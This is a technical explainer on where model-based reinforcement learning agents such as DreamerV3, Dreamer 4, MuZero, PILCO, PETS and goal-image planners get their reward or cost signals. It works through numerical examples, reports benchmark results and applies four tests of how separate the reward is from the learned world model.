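| G₀ = 0.997 × (0.05 × 3.991 + 0.95 × G₁) | 3.979 | 3.032 |
| G₀ minus the critic's 3.5 | +0.479 | −0.468 |

Training makes opening the crafting table more likely if the reward predictor is right, and less likely if it misses the reward. The critic is correct in both cases, but with λ at 0.95 it recovers only 5% of the missing reward. The critic won't stay correct after a miss, because it trains on the same imagined returns, and its target for the state after the first step is now 2.991 instead of 3.991.

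In the first two versions of Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues hold the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn from it. Otherwise, training the actor could raise the predicted return by changing the model's predictions instead of the actor's behaviour.

### The critic also learns from real rewards

The actor learns only from imagined rollouts, but Hafner and colleagues also train DreamerV3's critic on sequences of stored experience. This replay loss has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined rollouts. They added it for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

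For each state in a stored sequence, the program uses the imagined return from that state to estimate how much reward the current actor would get. It then works backwards along the sequence, computing λ-returns from these estimates and the rewards the environment gave. Predicted rewards therefore still enter the target, but they cover the future beyond the recorded steps.

Suppose a stored game includes the pickaxe from the example. The replay target for the state before the crafting step is 1 + 0.997 × 3, or 3.991, and the imagined target is still 2.991. If the critic trains on both equally often, it settles at the weighted average:

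(2.991 + 0.3 × 3.991) / 1.3 ≈ 3.22

The recorded reward offsets a little under a quarter of the error. MuZero uses measured rewards more regularly, since every value target in its original Atari version starts with ten of them.

The replay loss can help most when a reward lies beyond the 15 imagined steps, because the actor's training then depends on the critic. It helps much less with a reward inside the rollout. In the example, making the pickaxe still has an imagined return of 2.991, which is lower than the 3.22 the critic now predicts. Training therefore discourages the action that earns the reward, and only a better reward predictor would fix this.

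### How DreamerV3 scales and encodes reward

Rewards differ enormously in size from task to task, and Hafner and colleagues wanted one configuration to cope with all of them. They use a compression function called symlog and its inverse, symexp:

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1)

Symlog turns 10,000 into about 9.2 and 100 into about 4.6, and barely changes small numbers. Compression alone distorts uncertain rewards, as it does in MuZero. If a step gives a reward of 0 or 100 with equal probability, a network trained with squared error on the compressed rewards would learn to predict the average of the compressed values, about 2.31. That converts back to a reward of about 9, instead of the true average of 50.

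The reward predictor avoids this by spreading probability over a set of fixed values, or bins, that run from symexp(−20) to symexp(20). Two-hot encoding represents each training target by the two nearest bins. If they are at 53.6 and 147.4, a reward of 100 puts a weight of 0.51 on the lower one and 0.49 on the upper one, and their weighted average is 100 again. Since the program averages the uncompressed values, a predictor that has learned the uncertain reward perfectly gives 50. MuZero's arrangement gives about 30. (At one point Hafner and colleagues describe the reward loss as a squared error on symlog values, but their implementation details and list of changes both give the two-hot version.)

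These bins reach from about −485 million to +485 million, so an extra 0.01% of probability on the top bin would add roughly 48,500 to a predicted reward. Hafner and colleagues noticed that random starting weights could produce large predicted rewards and delay learning. They set the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero, which makes every bin equally likely at the start of training. Because the bins are symmetric around zero, every prediction then starts at 0.

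The third adjustment is to the actor, whose loss includes a small bonus for randomness, with a fixed weight of 0.0003, to keep it exploring. The effect of a fixed bonus depends on the size of the returns, so DreamerV3 divides the difference between return and critic by max(1, S), where S is a smoothed range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of returns. If S is 200, a difference of 10 becomes 0.05. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change that result, because S would also grow tenfold. When rewards are rare and S is below 1, DreamerV3 leaves the differences unchanged, since enlarging them would mostly enlarge noise. Multiplying the rewards by ten then does change how strongly the actor pursues them.

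None of this changes the written reward function's ranking of outcomes, whereas EfficientZero's clipping can make two different rewards equal. DreamerV3 found diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. All ten runs obtained at least one within 100 million steps, although by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced one. DreamerV3 also averaged 1,852 in Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored 0, so a learned reward predictor alone doesn't explain MuZero's failure in that game.

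### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (September 2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, which learns to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. They had robots in mind, since letting a half-trained robot experiment is often unsafe and giving it rewards in real time is difficult. Dreamer 4 learns from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of Minecraft that contractors played for OpenAI, with video, mouse and keyboard actions, and a log of game events.

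Dreamer 4's world model consists of a tokenizer, which compresses each frame into a set of vectors called tokens, and a dynamics model, which predicts the tokens of the next frame. Both are transformers, networks that use attention to combine information from different tokens. The tokenizer has 400 million parameters and the dynamics model has 1.6 billion.

Dreamer 4's pretraining uses no reward and no tasks. The tokenizer learns by reconstructing frames with some patches hidden, and is then frozen. The dynamics model learns to predict video and needs few action labels. With actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it reached 85% of the accuracy of a fully labelled model on one measure of image quality and 100% on another. After pretraining, the agent can simulate Minecraft in some detail, and reward has not influenced any of its weights.

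Fine-tuning adds the reward. Hafner and colleagues chose 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and used the event log to give a reward of 1 when a player completes a task. They insert extra "agent tokens" into the dynamics transformer, each carrying the current task, and attach a policy output and a reward output to them:

L = −Σ ln p(aₜ₊ₙ | hₜ) − Σ ln p(rₜ₊ₙ | hₜ), with n from 0 to 8

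Here h is the transformer's output at the agent token. The policy learns to copy what the human player did on this step and the next eight, and the reward predictor learns to predict the rewards for the same steps. The model also continues to train on video prediction so that it keeps its earlier abilities.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, Hafner and colleagues freeze the whole transformer, add a critic, and train only the policy and the critic on imagined rollouts. The reward output predicts the reward at each step, and the λ-return has the same form as before. They drop the replay loss, so the agent now trains on measured rewards only during fine-tuning, and the critic learns entirely from predictions.

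Hafner and colleagues also replaced Reinforce with PMPO, which uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. In the pickaxe example, if the predictor gives 0.6 instead of 1, the difference falls from 0.479 to 0.100. Under Reinforce the push towards the crafting table would shrink by about four-fifths, but under PMPO it stays the same. If the predictor misses the reward completely, the difference turns negative and the push still reverses. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the one that copied human players, which should limit how much an error in the reward predictor can change it.

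Freezing the transformer was not essential. Hafner and colleagues got slightly better results by training all of it in the last phase, but this took more computation, and they had to keep applying the video and reward losses to preserve what those parts had learned.

### Two partial separations

Agent tokens can attend to everything else in the transformer, but nothing else can attend to them, so the world model predicts the next frame without access to the task. Players trying to mine diamonds find more of them than players building a house, so a model with access to the task could learn to predict diamonds merely because the task is to mine them. With the attention mask, the task can affect the imagined world only through the policy's actions.

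The mask limits what information the network uses when it makes a prediction, but it doesn't stop training from changing the weights. Because the agent tokens read the world tokens, errors in reward prediction can pass back along the same connections and change the weights that produce the world tokens. Hafner and colleagues don't describe stopping the gradient there.

The training data is also split, because successes are rare in ordinary play. Half of the sequences are drawn at random from the recordings, and the other half show a player completing one of the tasks. The policy learns to copy people only from the successful half. The video-prediction loss applies only to the random half, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations".

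Made-up numbers illustrate the risk. Suppose that 2 of 100 ordinary sequences of deep mining turn up a diamond. Adding 100 sequences chosen because they contain a diamond gives 102 successes in 200, and a world model trained on all of them would predict a diamond about half the time. A policy trained inside that model would learn to value deep mining far too highly. The reward predictor does train on the enriched mixture, but this should do less harm because the predictor mainly has to recognize a completed task from what the world model has already generated. It could still be biased towards predicting success when the generated image is unclear.

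Hafner and colleagues report that items in Dreamer 4's imagined inventory are sometimes hard to make out or change over time, and the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds. Dreamer 4 also receives only the screen image, without the inventory counts that DreamerV3 had. A written reward rule would therefore have to identify items from sometimes unclear images, and a programmer would need another trained network to do that.

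### Did training on predicted reward help in the real game?

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 60-minute episodes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. Three of the agents only copy human play. One learns from scratch, one starts from Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model, and one is Dreamer 4 after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning.

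| Agent | Log | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, from scratch | 97.3 | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Copying, from Gemma 3 | 98.5 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| Copying, from the world model | 99.6 | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Full Dreamer 4 | 99.1 | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of practising on predicted reward. Practice raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one in successful episodes from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. It made almost no difference to the easy items. So the predicted rewards were accurate enough for behaviour learned entirely in imagination to work in the real game. But much of the improvement over copying from scratch came earlier, when the policy was still imitating people and not yet maximizing any reward.

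The diamond result comes from only seven successful episodes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1.4%. It also isn't directly comparable to DreamerV3's 0.4%, because DreamerV3 learned by playing, in episodes half as long, and had simplified crafting actions.

People also supplied more of the objective in Dreamer 4. During the tests, it follows a fixed list of 25 task prompts, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. The list, which is outside the network, includes the knowledge that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which DreamerV3 had to discover for itself. Dreamer 4's learned policy only has to carry out each item.

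### The four tests

| Test | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Pass | Pass |
| Decision | Fail, though the critic also learns from recorded rewards | Fail |
| Weights | Fail | Pass in pretraining, fail in fine-tuning |
| Replacement | Fail | Pass among the 20 trained tasks, fail for a new one |

DreamerV3's reward comes from the environment's code, and Dreamer 4's comes from a rule that people applied to a log of game events. Training changes neither the code nor the rule. Dreamer 4 fails the decision test more clearly, because its reinforcement learning uses no recorded reward. The event log still influences its policy indirectly, by determining which human play the policy copies.

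On the weights test, DreamerV3 separates reward from the world model less than DreamerV2 does in one respect. DreamerV2 kept value error from changing the world model. Hafner and colleagues describe a DreamerV3 experiment that blocks both reward and value gradients from shaping the latent state, which implies that both normally shape it. Dreamer 4 comes closer to passing, because its tokenizer never trains on reward and its dynamics model does so only after pretraining.

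To give DreamerV3 a new task, a builder would have to retrain the reward predictor, critic and actor. The builder could compute the new rewards from stored observations if they contain enough information, and the rest of the world model would probably remain useful because it learned mostly from reconstruction. In Dreamer 4, switching between trained tasks requires only changing the task input. A task outside the 20 trained ones would need new labels on the recordings, then more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the compute-intensive video pretraining could stay as it is.

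### Work since Dreamer 4

Hafner and colleagues do not appear to have published a successor to Dreamer 4 in 2026. At the end of November, Hafner still listed it as the latest version on his website. He has left Google DeepMind and now runs Embo, a company developing AI for general-purpose robots.

Embo announced $110 million in funding on 23 November, according to Playtech's *NVIDIA investește într-un startup care a atras 110 milioane de dolari* (2026). Its plan resembles Dreamer 4's. Embo intends to pretrain a model on internet video, adapt it with data from its own humanoid robots, and use reinforcement learning, including practice in imagined scenarios. It has yet to show that the system works reliably. *Стартап Embo собрал $110 млн на создание «ИИ-мозга» для роботов* (2026) describes the reinforcement learning as feedback on the results of the robot's actions. Internet videos have no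 event log, so someone or something must decide which results count as good, and this description leaves open who or what that is.

Other researchers have continued to build on the earlier Dreamer design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) keeps training the agent during each test episode so that it can remember the layout of a new maze. This training freezes the encoder and decoder and drops the reconstruction loss, but keeps the reward loss. In the largest two-dimensional maze tested, it raised DreamerV3's average score from 46.2 to 185.0, compared with 201.0 for a human player.

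The method gives reward a larger role in the world model than DreamerV3 does. During the test, reward error continues to adjust the sequence model without image reconstruction, although the losses for predicting the next latent state remain. The agent also needs a real reward signal throughout the episode, whereas an ordinary DreamerV3 agent can act without one after training.

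## Which research agents plan with a reward or cost function that is not learned?

Some agents learn only how the world responds to their actions and score the predicted states with a function that a person wrote. PILCO and PETS, two agents for robot control, are the clearest examples. Their states consist of physical quantities such as angles, positions and speeds, so a written function can score the predictions directly. Agents that work from camera images usually can't do this. Many of them instead plan towards an image of the goal, which makes a learned network part of the scoring.

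Control researchers usually write a cost, which the agent minimizes, instead of a reward. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the four tests apply to both.

### PILCO and its cost formula

PILCO trains a policy inside a learned model of a machine. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, use a Gaussian process as the model. This is a statistical method that predicts a range of outcomes, and the range widens where the method has little data. The model takes the current state and control signal and predicts how the state will change. It does not predict cost, which comes from a formula:

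c(x) = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the state x to the target, and σ sets how quickly the cost rises with distance. One of PILCO's tasks is to swing up a pendulum that hangs from a moving cart and then balance it. The simulated pendulum is 0.5 metres long and σ is 0.25 metres. The cost is 0.08 when the tip is 0.1 metres from its target, 0.39 at 0.25 metres and 0.86 at 0.5 metres, and then it levels off just below 1.

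PILCO starts by applying random controls and recording what happens. It fits its model to the data, predicts the likely states over the next few seconds under its current policy, and adds up the expected cost. Because the cost formula is differentiable, PILCO can calculate how each policy parameter affects the total and adjust the parameters to reduce it. It then runs the improved policy on the real machine, adds the new data and repeats.

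Because the cost levels off far from the target, PILCO also explores without a separate exploration bonus. With σ at 0.25, a plan that is certain to end 1 metre from the target has a cost of almost exactly 1. A plan that is equally likely to end 0.5 or 1.5 metres away has an expected cost of about 0.93, so PILCO chooses the uncertain plan. Near the target it favours certainty, since ending exactly on the target has a cost of 0 and ending 0.25 metres to either side has a cost of 0.39.

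PILCO learned to swing up and balance a real pendulum from 17.5 seconds of experience. In simulation, it learned to ride a unicycle from about 30 seconds of experience and then stayed upright in about 93% of test runs. The written cost function alone did not guarantee success. When Deisenroth and colleagues kept it but removed the model's uncertainty from its predictions, the success rate on the simulated pendulum fell from 94.52% to 0%.

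### How PETS chooses an action

PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) plans every action afresh instead of training a policy. Its model, described by Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, consists of five neural networks. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it. The networks train on different random samples of the same recordings, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere.

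Before each real action, PETS goes through a loop:

1. It samples candidate sequences of actions from a probability distribution.
2. For each sequence, it makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and uses the networks to predict each particle's path step by step.
3. It applies the written reward function to every predicted state and action, averages over the particles and adds up the steps.
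4. It shifts the distribution towards the sequences that scored best, then samples again. This search is called the cross-entropy method.
5. After several rounds, it carries out only the first action of the best plan, observes the new state and starts over.

In symbols, the score of a sequence is

Σ_τ (1/P) Σ_p r(s_τᵖ, a_τ)

where τ counts the steps, p counts the P particles and r is the written function. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020), which builds on PETS, describes the same calculation: each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, and the resulting spread of particles determines the reward of the plan.

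PETS scores each particle before averaging, so one bad possible outcome can lower a plan's score substantially. Suppose a cart should stop at position 1, and its reward is minus the squared distance from there. With four particles for simplicity, plan A ends at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, for an average reward of −0.005. Plan B ends at 1.0 three times and at 2.0 once, for an average of −0.25. PETS selects A, even though B hits the target more often, because one of B's possible outcomes is far from the target. MuZero's reward output can misestimate the average reward in cases like this, even after perfect training, because it averages compressed rewards.

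On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed 8 times less experience than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times less than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard agents without world models. On all four of its test tasks, PETS reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials. The comparison slightly favors PETS because it can apply the reward function to any state it predicts, while the other agents learn only from the rewards of states they have visited.

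If a builder edits the reward function, PETS uses the new version in its next plan, because it has no policy or value function trained on the old one. Chua and colleagues list reusing a model for a new reward as an advantage of model-based learning, but their experiments don't test it. It could work poorly because PETS collects most of its data while pursuing the old reward, so its model may be inaccurate in the situations the new reward favours. PETS also ignores any reward beyond the end of its planned action sequence, and planning a longer sequence takes more computation and lets prediction errors build up further.

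### What the function has to be able to read

A programmer can write a reward or cost function by hand for the half-cheetah's state because they know what each of its 17 numbers measures. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and none of them is the height of a block above the table. The height affects many of the pixels, but so do the lighting, the camera angle and the robot's arm. Latent states, including MuZero's, raise the same problem.

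PILCO avoided this problem on a robot arm that cost about $370 and had no joint position sensors. Deisenroth and colleagues pointed a depth camera at the arm and wrote a tracking program that found the block in the gripper by its colour and calculated the 3D coordinates of its centre. Those coordinates were PILCO's entire state, and the cost function measured the block's distance from the top of the tower. The arm learned to stack each block from about 50 seconds of experience, or 230 seconds for five blocks.

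The tracker was external to the learned model, so the arm kept the separation that PILCO had on the pendulum. But the camera's depth readings were only accurate to about 1 centimetre at 2 metres, and the target position came from a single noisy reading. Colour tracking also suits foam blocks much better than most household tasks; for example, it would be hard to write a program that measures how neatly a shirt is folded.

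### Planning towards a picture of the goal

An encoder turns an image into an embedding, and similar scenes should have similar embeddings. If the builder has a photograph of the finished task, the agent can encode it and search for actions whose predicted result has a nearby embedding, so nobody has to define the task in terms of positions or angles.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, use the squared distance between the two embeddings as the cost:

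C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖²

Here ẑ_T is the predicted embedding at the end of the plan and z_g is the embedding of the goal image. The encoder is a frozen copy of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They trained a predictor on recorded actions and images without any rewards, then searched for plans with the cross-entropy method, as PETS does. The agent reached the goal in 98% of trials in a maze, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% in Push-T, where it must push a T-shaped block into a given position.

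The formula is fixed, like PILCO's, but the encoder determines what counts as near. When Zhou and colleagues kept the formula and tried three other encoders, success in Push-T fell to between 20% and 44%. ResNet, an image classifier, did worst there but still reached 98% in the maze. Some of the drop in Push-T may come from worse predictions, since each encoder needs its own predictor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect on the cost function.

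Real robots have also used this kind of cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) introduces V-JEPA 2-AC, which adds a predictor to a frozen video encoder. The predictor trained on about 62 hours of robot video with no labels for task, reward or success. The cost sums the absolute, rather than squared, differences between the predicted and goal embeddings. The researchers tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each lab. The table compares the average success rates of V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo, a policy trained to copy recorded robot behaviour.

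| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In the pick-and-place tasks, people specified the objective with three images instead of only a final one. The images showed the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished result, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule of 4, 10 and 4 steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres when the correct movement was 10. The robot can recover from that kind of error because it replans after every action.

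### When the distance measures the wrong thing

A cost based on the distance between whole images depends on everything in them. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) gives the formula for such a cost, using an encoder that describes an image with 256 patches of 1,280 numbers each. The formula weights all 327,680 numbers equally, whether they describe the object, the arm or the wall behind them.

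Suppose a misplaced arm adds 9 to the cost and a misplaced block adds 1. One plan moves the arm to where it appears in the goal image but never touches the block, for a cost of 1. Another puts the block exactly on target but leaves the arm somewhere else, for a cost of 9. The planner picks the first and fails the task. With a hand-written cost function of the block's position, it would pick the second.

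*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) reports this failure in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In all nine object tasks, moving the robot's hand by 5 centimetres changed every image distance the researchers tried far more than leaving the object just far enough off target to fail. A planner using one such distance solved none of six tasks that included pressing a button, pushing an object and opening a drawer. It succeeded in 100% of trials at closing a drawer and 96% at reaching around a wall, where success presumably depends mostly on getting the arm into place. The tests used exact dynamics instead of learned predictions, which suggests that the cost function caused the failures.

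Researchers have tried to fix this by changing the embedding. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes it around objects and reports an overall success rate of 86.1% in robot-arm planning, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2's encoder. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its rate to 58.3%, so better predictions explain part of the gap. But even with actual observations instead of predictions, distance in V-JEPA 2.1's embedding tracked the arm's real distance from the goal less closely than distance in Slot-JEPA's did.

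Other agents learn the cost itself. The agent in *Progress-JEPA* (2026) learns from recordings to estimate how far apart two states are in time, and it plans with that estimate on two of its four tasks. On the other two, it uses the ordinary distance but measures it in an embedding shaped by this training. On one of those two, moving a cube, its success rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than that of LeWorldModel, an earlier 2026 agent. A learned temporal distance does not always help, since another one also solved none of the six Meta-World tasks. When such an estimate replaces the formula, the planner again depends on a trained output, but the training needs no reward data.

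*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains its encoder and predictor together instead of freezing the encoder first. This risks collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same embedding. Prediction would then be perfect, but the distance to every goal would be 0, so the planner would score all plans as equally successful. A second training loss prevents this by spreading the embeddings out in a bell-shaped distribution. The model has only 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than planners built on large vision networks. Its success rate in Push-T was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier design.

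Most of these tests use goals only a short way off. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) follows LeWorldModel's protocol, in which the goal is 25 steps away. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) set goals 100 steps away in *LeWAM* and reached a success rate of 46.2%, compared with 10.9% for earlier planners of this kind. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, the rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7%. LeWAM also learns which actions are likely in its training data and uses its world model to compare only those, so its plans depend on past behaviour as well as on the goal.

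### Learning the world first and the reward later

A goal image can specify a task like putting a cup on a shelf, but not one like walking quickly while using little energy. Another approach is to learn about the environment without a task and add an ordinary reward function afterwards.

Plan2Explore (Sekar et al., 2020) builds on Dreamer. During exploration, several networks predict what will follow each action, and the agent receives a reward for reaching situations where their predictions disagree. This exploration reward fails the source test because it is computed from learned networks. When a task arrives, the agent uses the task's reward function to label its stored experience, trains a reward predictor on the labels, and trains a policy in imagined rollouts.

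The later step can therefore work without new experience, but it still needs reward labels for the stored data. Labeling takes almost no work if a written function can compute the rewards, but a great deal if a person has to judge each step. Plan2Explore can also collect some extra episodes with the task's reward, which helps where its earlier exploration missed something important.

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, do not need a reward predictor or any retraining for a new task. The method trains two networks without reward. The backward network, B, describes a state as a list of numbers. The forward network, F, describes in matching terms which states the agent will tend to visit after an action. A new reward function r enters through an average over labelled states:

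z = average of r(s) · B(s)

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z

The list z describes the task, and Q estimates the return from taking action a in state s. During training, the method prepares policies for many values of z, so the agent can follow the policy for the new task as soon as it has computed the average.

The method needs more labels when rewards are rarer. If one state in a hundred earns a reward of 1, then 1,000 randomly chosen labels will include about 10 rewarded states, and that count will typically vary by about 3 by chance. With 10,000 labels, the count is about 100 and typically varies by about 10, so the relative error falls from around 30% to 10%. The method depends on its learned networks for everything else, and lists of limited length blur fine distinctions between rewards. A builder can replace the reward without retraining, but the agent applies the written function only to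 the labelled states, not to predicted future states.

### Twelve agents and the four tests

The table applies the four tests to twelve agents, chosen as prominent examples of each approach rather than as a random sample. Some are versions of the same design. TD-MPC2, a control agent that plans in a latent space, represents agents that learn to predict reward but belong to neither the MuZero nor the Dreamer family. Cosmos is a video-generation model that the V-JEPA 2 researchers adapted for planning with a goal image. The answers describe the published designs, and individual implementations may differ.

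| Agent | Source | Decision | Weights | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PILCO | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail, the policy must retrain |
| PETS | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AlphaZero | Pass | Partly, for finished games | Does not apply | Fail |
| DINO-WM | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass for image goals |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass for image goals |
| LeWorldModel | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass for image goals |
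| Cosmos with a goal image | Partly | Pass | Pass | Pass for image goals |
| MuZero (Atari) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| EfficientZero | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| DreamerV3 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Dreamer 4 | Pass | Fail | Pass in pretraining only | Pass among trained tasks only |
| TD-MPC2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The four goal-image planners only partly pass the source test, because a person chose the distance formula but a trained encoder produces the numbers it compares. They pass the decision test in the sense that they use this cost directly, without a second network to estimate it.

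Eight of the twelve agents pass the source test, six pass the decision test, six pass the weights test, and five pass the replacement test if the goal-image planners count as passes. Only PETS passes all four without qualification. These totals depend heavily on the choice of agents. Four others rely on learned reward: SimPLe, which trains a policy inside a video predictor for Atari games; PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer; MBPO, whose networks predict the next state and reward together; and Plan2Explore. Adding them would raise the failures on the decision test from 5 of 12 to 9 of 16.

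## Does reward have to shape the world model's weights?

MuZero on Atari and DreamerV3 both fail the weights test, because errors in predicted reward change the same weights that describe the world. Researchers have tested whether this is necessary by training the same agent with and without letting reward error change those weights. The answer seems to depend on what else the world model learns to predict.

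### How a reward error reaches the encoder

Suppose an encoder compresses two facts about a scene into one number, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 if a lamp is visible and x₂ is 1 if a door is visible. A reward predictor takes z and outputs r̂ = uz. Both encoder weights start at 0.5, and u starts at 1.

The agent sees the lamp but no door and receives a reward of 1, whereas the predictor had output 0.5. With the loss ½(r̂ − r)² and a step size of 0.1, training raises the predictor's weight u from 1 to 1.025 and the lamp's weight w₁ from 0.5 to 0.55. The door's weight doesn't change. The latent state now responds more strongly to lamps than to doors, and so does every other part of the agent that takes it as input.

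Stopping the gradient keeps the change to u and cancels the change to w₁. The predictor can therefore use only the features that the other losses have put into z. If those features omit something the reward depends on, the predictor can't recover it.

A builder can also do the reverse, letting the reward error adjust the world model's weights and blocking the image reconstruction error. Comparing both versions with the full agent gives a rough idea of which signal the world model needs.

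### Stopping gradients in Dreamer

The earliest comparison replaced the image loss instead of stopping its gradient. Hafner and colleagues trained the first Dreamer's world model in three ways: by reconstructing images, by matching each latent state to its own image and not to other images (a contrastive loss), and by predicting reward alone. Reconstruction did best on most of the control tasks. The contrastive loss solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. Mohammad Babaeizadeh and colleagues later found something similar for models that predict only reward. Hafner and colleagues thought reward alone should be enough in principle, given a large and varied dataset. They expected it to fall short when data are limited, especially if rewards are rare, because most recorded steps then provide little information about what matters.

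Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games, keeping all the losses but stopping one gradient at a time. They counted scores within 5% of each other as a tie.

| Gradient stopped | Games improved | Games worsened | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Image | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The image result leaves little doubt, but the reward result is nearly even. If stopping the gradient made no difference overall and each of the 37 untied games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 22 would occur about a third of the time.

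The average scores mostly agree. In the first two columns of the next table, 1 is a professional gamer's score. In the last column, 1 is the human world record, and any score above the record counts as 1.

| Version | Median, against gamer | Mean, against gamer | Mean, against record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward gradient stopped | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image gradient stopped | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

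The drop in the middle column, from 11.33 to 6.18, probably comes from one or two games. The column is a mean, and a few games on which the gamer scored poorly dominate it. Removing layer normalization, a minor part of the network, lowered the mean even further, to 5.95, while barely changing the other two columns.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that a latent state not shaped by past rewards may generalize better to new situations, which would explain the 15 improvements. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, and noise between training runs could also produce such improvements.

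The results may have been nearly equal because reward error had so little influence on the shared weights that removing it could hardly matter. DreamerV2 squashes rewards to between −1 and 1, and a prediction that is off by 1 adds 0.5 to the loss. If each of the 4,096 grey pixels in a reconstructed frame is off by only 0.05, together they add about 5. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that DreamerV2 can do without a weak reward signal, but it is much weaker evidence about a strong one.

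Image reconstruction can also miss small but important objects. In Video Pinball, where DreamerV2 did unusually badly, the ball fills only one of the image's 4,096 pixels, so a world model can miss it and still reconstruct the rest correctly. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the image loss provided too weak a training signal for the network to learn to represent the ball. The full agent also used its reward gradient to train the world model in this game, so that gradient didn't solve the problem at its normal strength.

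DreamerV3's version of the test covered 14 tasks from several domains. This time Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward and value gradients together. Reconstruction again mattered most, though they noted from the individual learning curves that reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. They also suggested that if the world model learns mostly from images, it could be pretrained on video without rewards. Dreamer 4's world model was later pretrained this way.

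Outside Hafner's group, the clearest drop in performance from blocking reward gradients appears in a driving simulator. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, combined a Dreamer-style world model with Soft Actor-Critic and trained the agent on curved motorway sections with other traffic. The full agent earned an average return of 371.4 over 50 test drives. When they stopped the gradients from reward and from predicting whether the episode continues, the return fell by about a quarter, to 280.8. When they stopped the image and sensor gradient instead, it fell to −5.6. Without any imagined rollouts, the agent scored −2.6, and the car tended to stay parked to avoid the penalty for crashing.

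A quarter is a much bigger drop than DreamerV2 had on most measures. The reward here has three parts (progress, position in the lane, and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the road), each with its own prediction output, so reward error may have mattered more. But the experiment covers only one type of road, and it stopped two gradients at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from stopping the reward gradient. The order of importance is still the same as in Dreamer.

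### MuZero's opposite principle

MuZero has no image loss to fall back on. Its world model learns only from errors in reward, value and policy, and the idea that justifies this is value equivalence, which Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalized in 2020. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of value functions, if it gives the same answer to

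E[r + γv(s′)]

for every state, every policy π in the first set and every function v in the second. The expectation is over the actions π takes and the states that follow. The model may be wrong about anything else.

Suppose a move in a game leads with equal probability to a win, worth 1, or a loss, worth −1. A model that always predicts a draw, worth 0, is wrong every time, but it gives the correct expected value of 0. For this value function, the model is as good as an accurate one and simpler, and a planner will choose the same moves with either.

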